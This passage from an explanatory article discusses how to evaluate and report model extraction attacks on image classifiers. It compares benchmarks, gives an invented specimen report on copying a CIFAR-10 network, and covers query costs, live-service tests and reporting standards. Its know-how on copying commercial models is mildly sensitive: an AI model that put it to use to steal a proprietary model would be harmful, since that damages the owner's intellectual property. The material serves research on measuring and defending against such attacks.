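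Some differences between attacks are hard to remove without changing the attacks themselves. In MEA-Bench, four attacks take their questions from a shared pool, while the other two rewrite or extend the questions as part of their method. Giving all six the same questions would disable that step. But if each attack keeps its own questions, a better score may come from better questions or from better training. Training one attack's substitute on another attack's questions and answers would separate the two effects.

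Even within one benchmark, some scores are not comparable. MEA-Bench uses a different pair of models in its defence experiments (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B) than in its attack experiments, so a copy's score in one cannot be compared with a score in the other. Its query budgets are also far smaller than those in the cases that Anthropic reported, the smallest of which involved more than 150,000 exchanges. MEA-Bench tests four of its attacks with up to 10,000 queries, and their ranking could change again at larger scales.

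*SoK* proposes another benchmark in which the service would return labels in one test, probabilities in another, and different kinds of explanation in others, while the task and the copier's other resources stay the same. A company could then see how much easier each kind of reply makes copying.

### A specimen report

The table below is a report on one imaginary copy, with invented figures. The baseline is the same kind of network trained on the same images, but with labels from people instead of from the target.

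| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | ResNet-34 trained from random weights on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images; weights published |
| Target's replies | Probabilities for all ten classes, rounded to four decimals |
| Copier's knowledge | The names of the ten classes, but not the target's architecture or training images |
| Query images | 20,000 photographs of the ten classes from a public website |
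| Overlap check | Removed 312 photographs that also appear in CIFAR-10 before choosing the 20,000 |
| Substitute | ResNet-18 trained from random weights |
| Queries | 20,000 for training and 2,000 for validation, 22,000 in total |
| Stopping rule | Keep the version with the highest agreement on the validation images |
| Evaluation inputs | All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, unmodified |
| Runs | Five, each with new query images and new random seeds |
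| Target's test accuracy | 94.0% |
| Copy's test accuracy | 86.0% on average (86.2, 85.4, 86.9, 84.8, 86.7) |
| Label agreement | 87.8% on average (88.1, 87.2, 88.6, 86.7, 88.4) |
| Baseline, average of five runs | 85.2% accuracy, 85.6% agreement |
| Target's 600 errors | The copy repeats the same wrong label on 270, the baseline on 170 |
| Average $\mathrm{KL}(f \Vert g)$ in nats, temperature 1 | 0.31 for the copy, 0.45 for the baseline |
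| Agreement by total queries | 57% at 3,000; 75% at 7,000; 83% at 12,000; 87.8% at 22,000 |
| Price of the queries | $26.40, at $1.20 per 1,000 |

Learning from the target's answers raised agreement by only 2.2 points over the baseline. The errors are much stronger evidence of copying, because the copy repeated 45% of the target's mistakes and the baseline only 28%. A reader given only the 87.8% agreement figure might have credited the attack with far more than it achieved, and could not have seen that its clearest effect was on shared mistakes.

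The curve is still rising at 22,000 queries, so the final score depends on the query budget as much as on the attack. A rival attack that reached 90% agreement with 40,000 queries would not necessarily be better. Reporting all five scores is also useful, because the best run alone, at 88.6%, is 0.8 points above the average.

The 22,000 queries do not include the 10,000 test images, because the researcher runs this target and can label them for free.

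### What a copy costs

The price of the queries is easier to interpret than their number, but it leaves out the cost of the computing needed to train the substitute, the failed attempts and the search for a suitable architecture. Oliynyk and colleagues note that nobody has a reliable way to estimate what it costs to build a model from scratch, so it is hard to say how much an attacker saves by stealing one.

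The estimated saving from extracting a model depends heavily on the assumed price of human labels. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* describes an attack on Clarifai's commercial service for detecting indecent images. The copy agreed with the service on 95.1% of evaluation inputs after about 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16. The same paper cites a labelling company's price of $6 per image, at which 1,800 human labels would cost $10,800. At the 3.3 to 4 cents per image implied by Shafran and colleagues' estimate for CIFAR-10, they would cost about $60 to $72.

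Query counts are hard to compare because one query can return very different amounts of information. For a CIFAR-10 image, a label is one of ten words, while an explanation that gives the influence of every colour value contains 3,072 numbers. Some explanations also require the service to run its model many times. *SoK* therefore recommends that researchers report how many requests the copier sends, how large and precise the replies are and, where possible, how many times the target model runs.

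Some researchers divide the number of queries by the number of weights in the target, to allow for its complexity. This can mislead when a large model does a simple task. If an attack needs 20,000 queries to copy either a network with one million weights or one with 20 million, the ratio makes the attack on the larger network look 20 times as efficient. Dividing by the number of training examples has a similar problem if many of those examples are nearly identical.

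Many published query budgets may also be unrealistic. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of deployed AI systems in which outsiders could not query most models. Some models allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries, and others had no limit, although a service that looks for suspicious behaviour might block a copier after as few as 100. Only a small fraction of the experiments in the 47 papers used fewer than 1,000 queries.

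### Testing on live services

Experiments on commercial services show whether an attack works outside the laboratory, but they are hard to compare or repeat. The service's owner rarely reveals the architecture, the training data or whether the model was pretrained, so researchers cannot check whether their query images overlap with the training data, and often cannot measure the target's accuracy on its original task. Readers would also want to know how often the service that detects indecent images gave its most common label, because high agreement is easy to reach when one label dominates.

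The owner may also change the model partway through an experiment. If an update changes 3% of the target's labels after the copier has collected the training data, a perfect copy of the old version agrees with the new one on only 97% of inputs. Sending the same few hundred inputs at the beginning and end of the experiment would reveal a change of that size, as long as the service doesn't randomize its answers.

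Oliynyk and colleagues still recommend testing attacks on real services, while keeping the set-up fixed. Researchers can rarely guarantee a fixed set-up when the model belongs to someone else, and copying it may also harm the owner's intellectual property. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both problems by attacking their own models on Amazon and BigML. Their queries went through real commercial systems, with their delays, prices and reply formats, but the researchers owned the models and knew exactly what they were copying.

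Such a test cannot measure how well an attack works on a company's largest proprietary models. Testing those may require querying the live service, in which case the report should give the dates of the queries and, if the provider discloses it, the model version.

### Can one standard serve every goal?

A common format for describing experiments would suit almost any extraction attack, because readers always need to know what the target was, what it returned, how many queries the copier sent, and how much the result varied between runs. Oliynyk and colleagues consider their recommendations general enough for other kinds of model, although the measure of success has to change. For a system that predicts a vehicle's path, for example, a natural measure is the distance in metres between two predicted paths.

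A single score or league table would be much less useful, because copiers want different things, and some may not want the whole model. Oliynyk and colleagues describe a study in which the copier wanted only some of the target's classes, and the same query budget produced a better copy of that part than of the whole. If a copier needs a model that recognises 10 of 100 animals, a score averaged over all 100 mostly measures performance on animals it doesn't need. With equal numbers of images per animal, a copy that matches the target on 98% of the relevant images and 50% of the others would have an overall agreement of only 54.8%.

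Publishing the target's and the copy's outputs for every evaluation input would be useful for more purposes than any fixed list of scores. Readers could then calculate agreement for a particular class, for a different mix of inputs or for only the inputs the target gets wrong, and could compare two copies image by image. For 10,000 images and ten classes, the labels and probabilities fit in a file of a few megabytes. Researchers who attack a commercial service may not have permission to publish its outputs, but those who train their own targets could publish theirs with almost no extra work.
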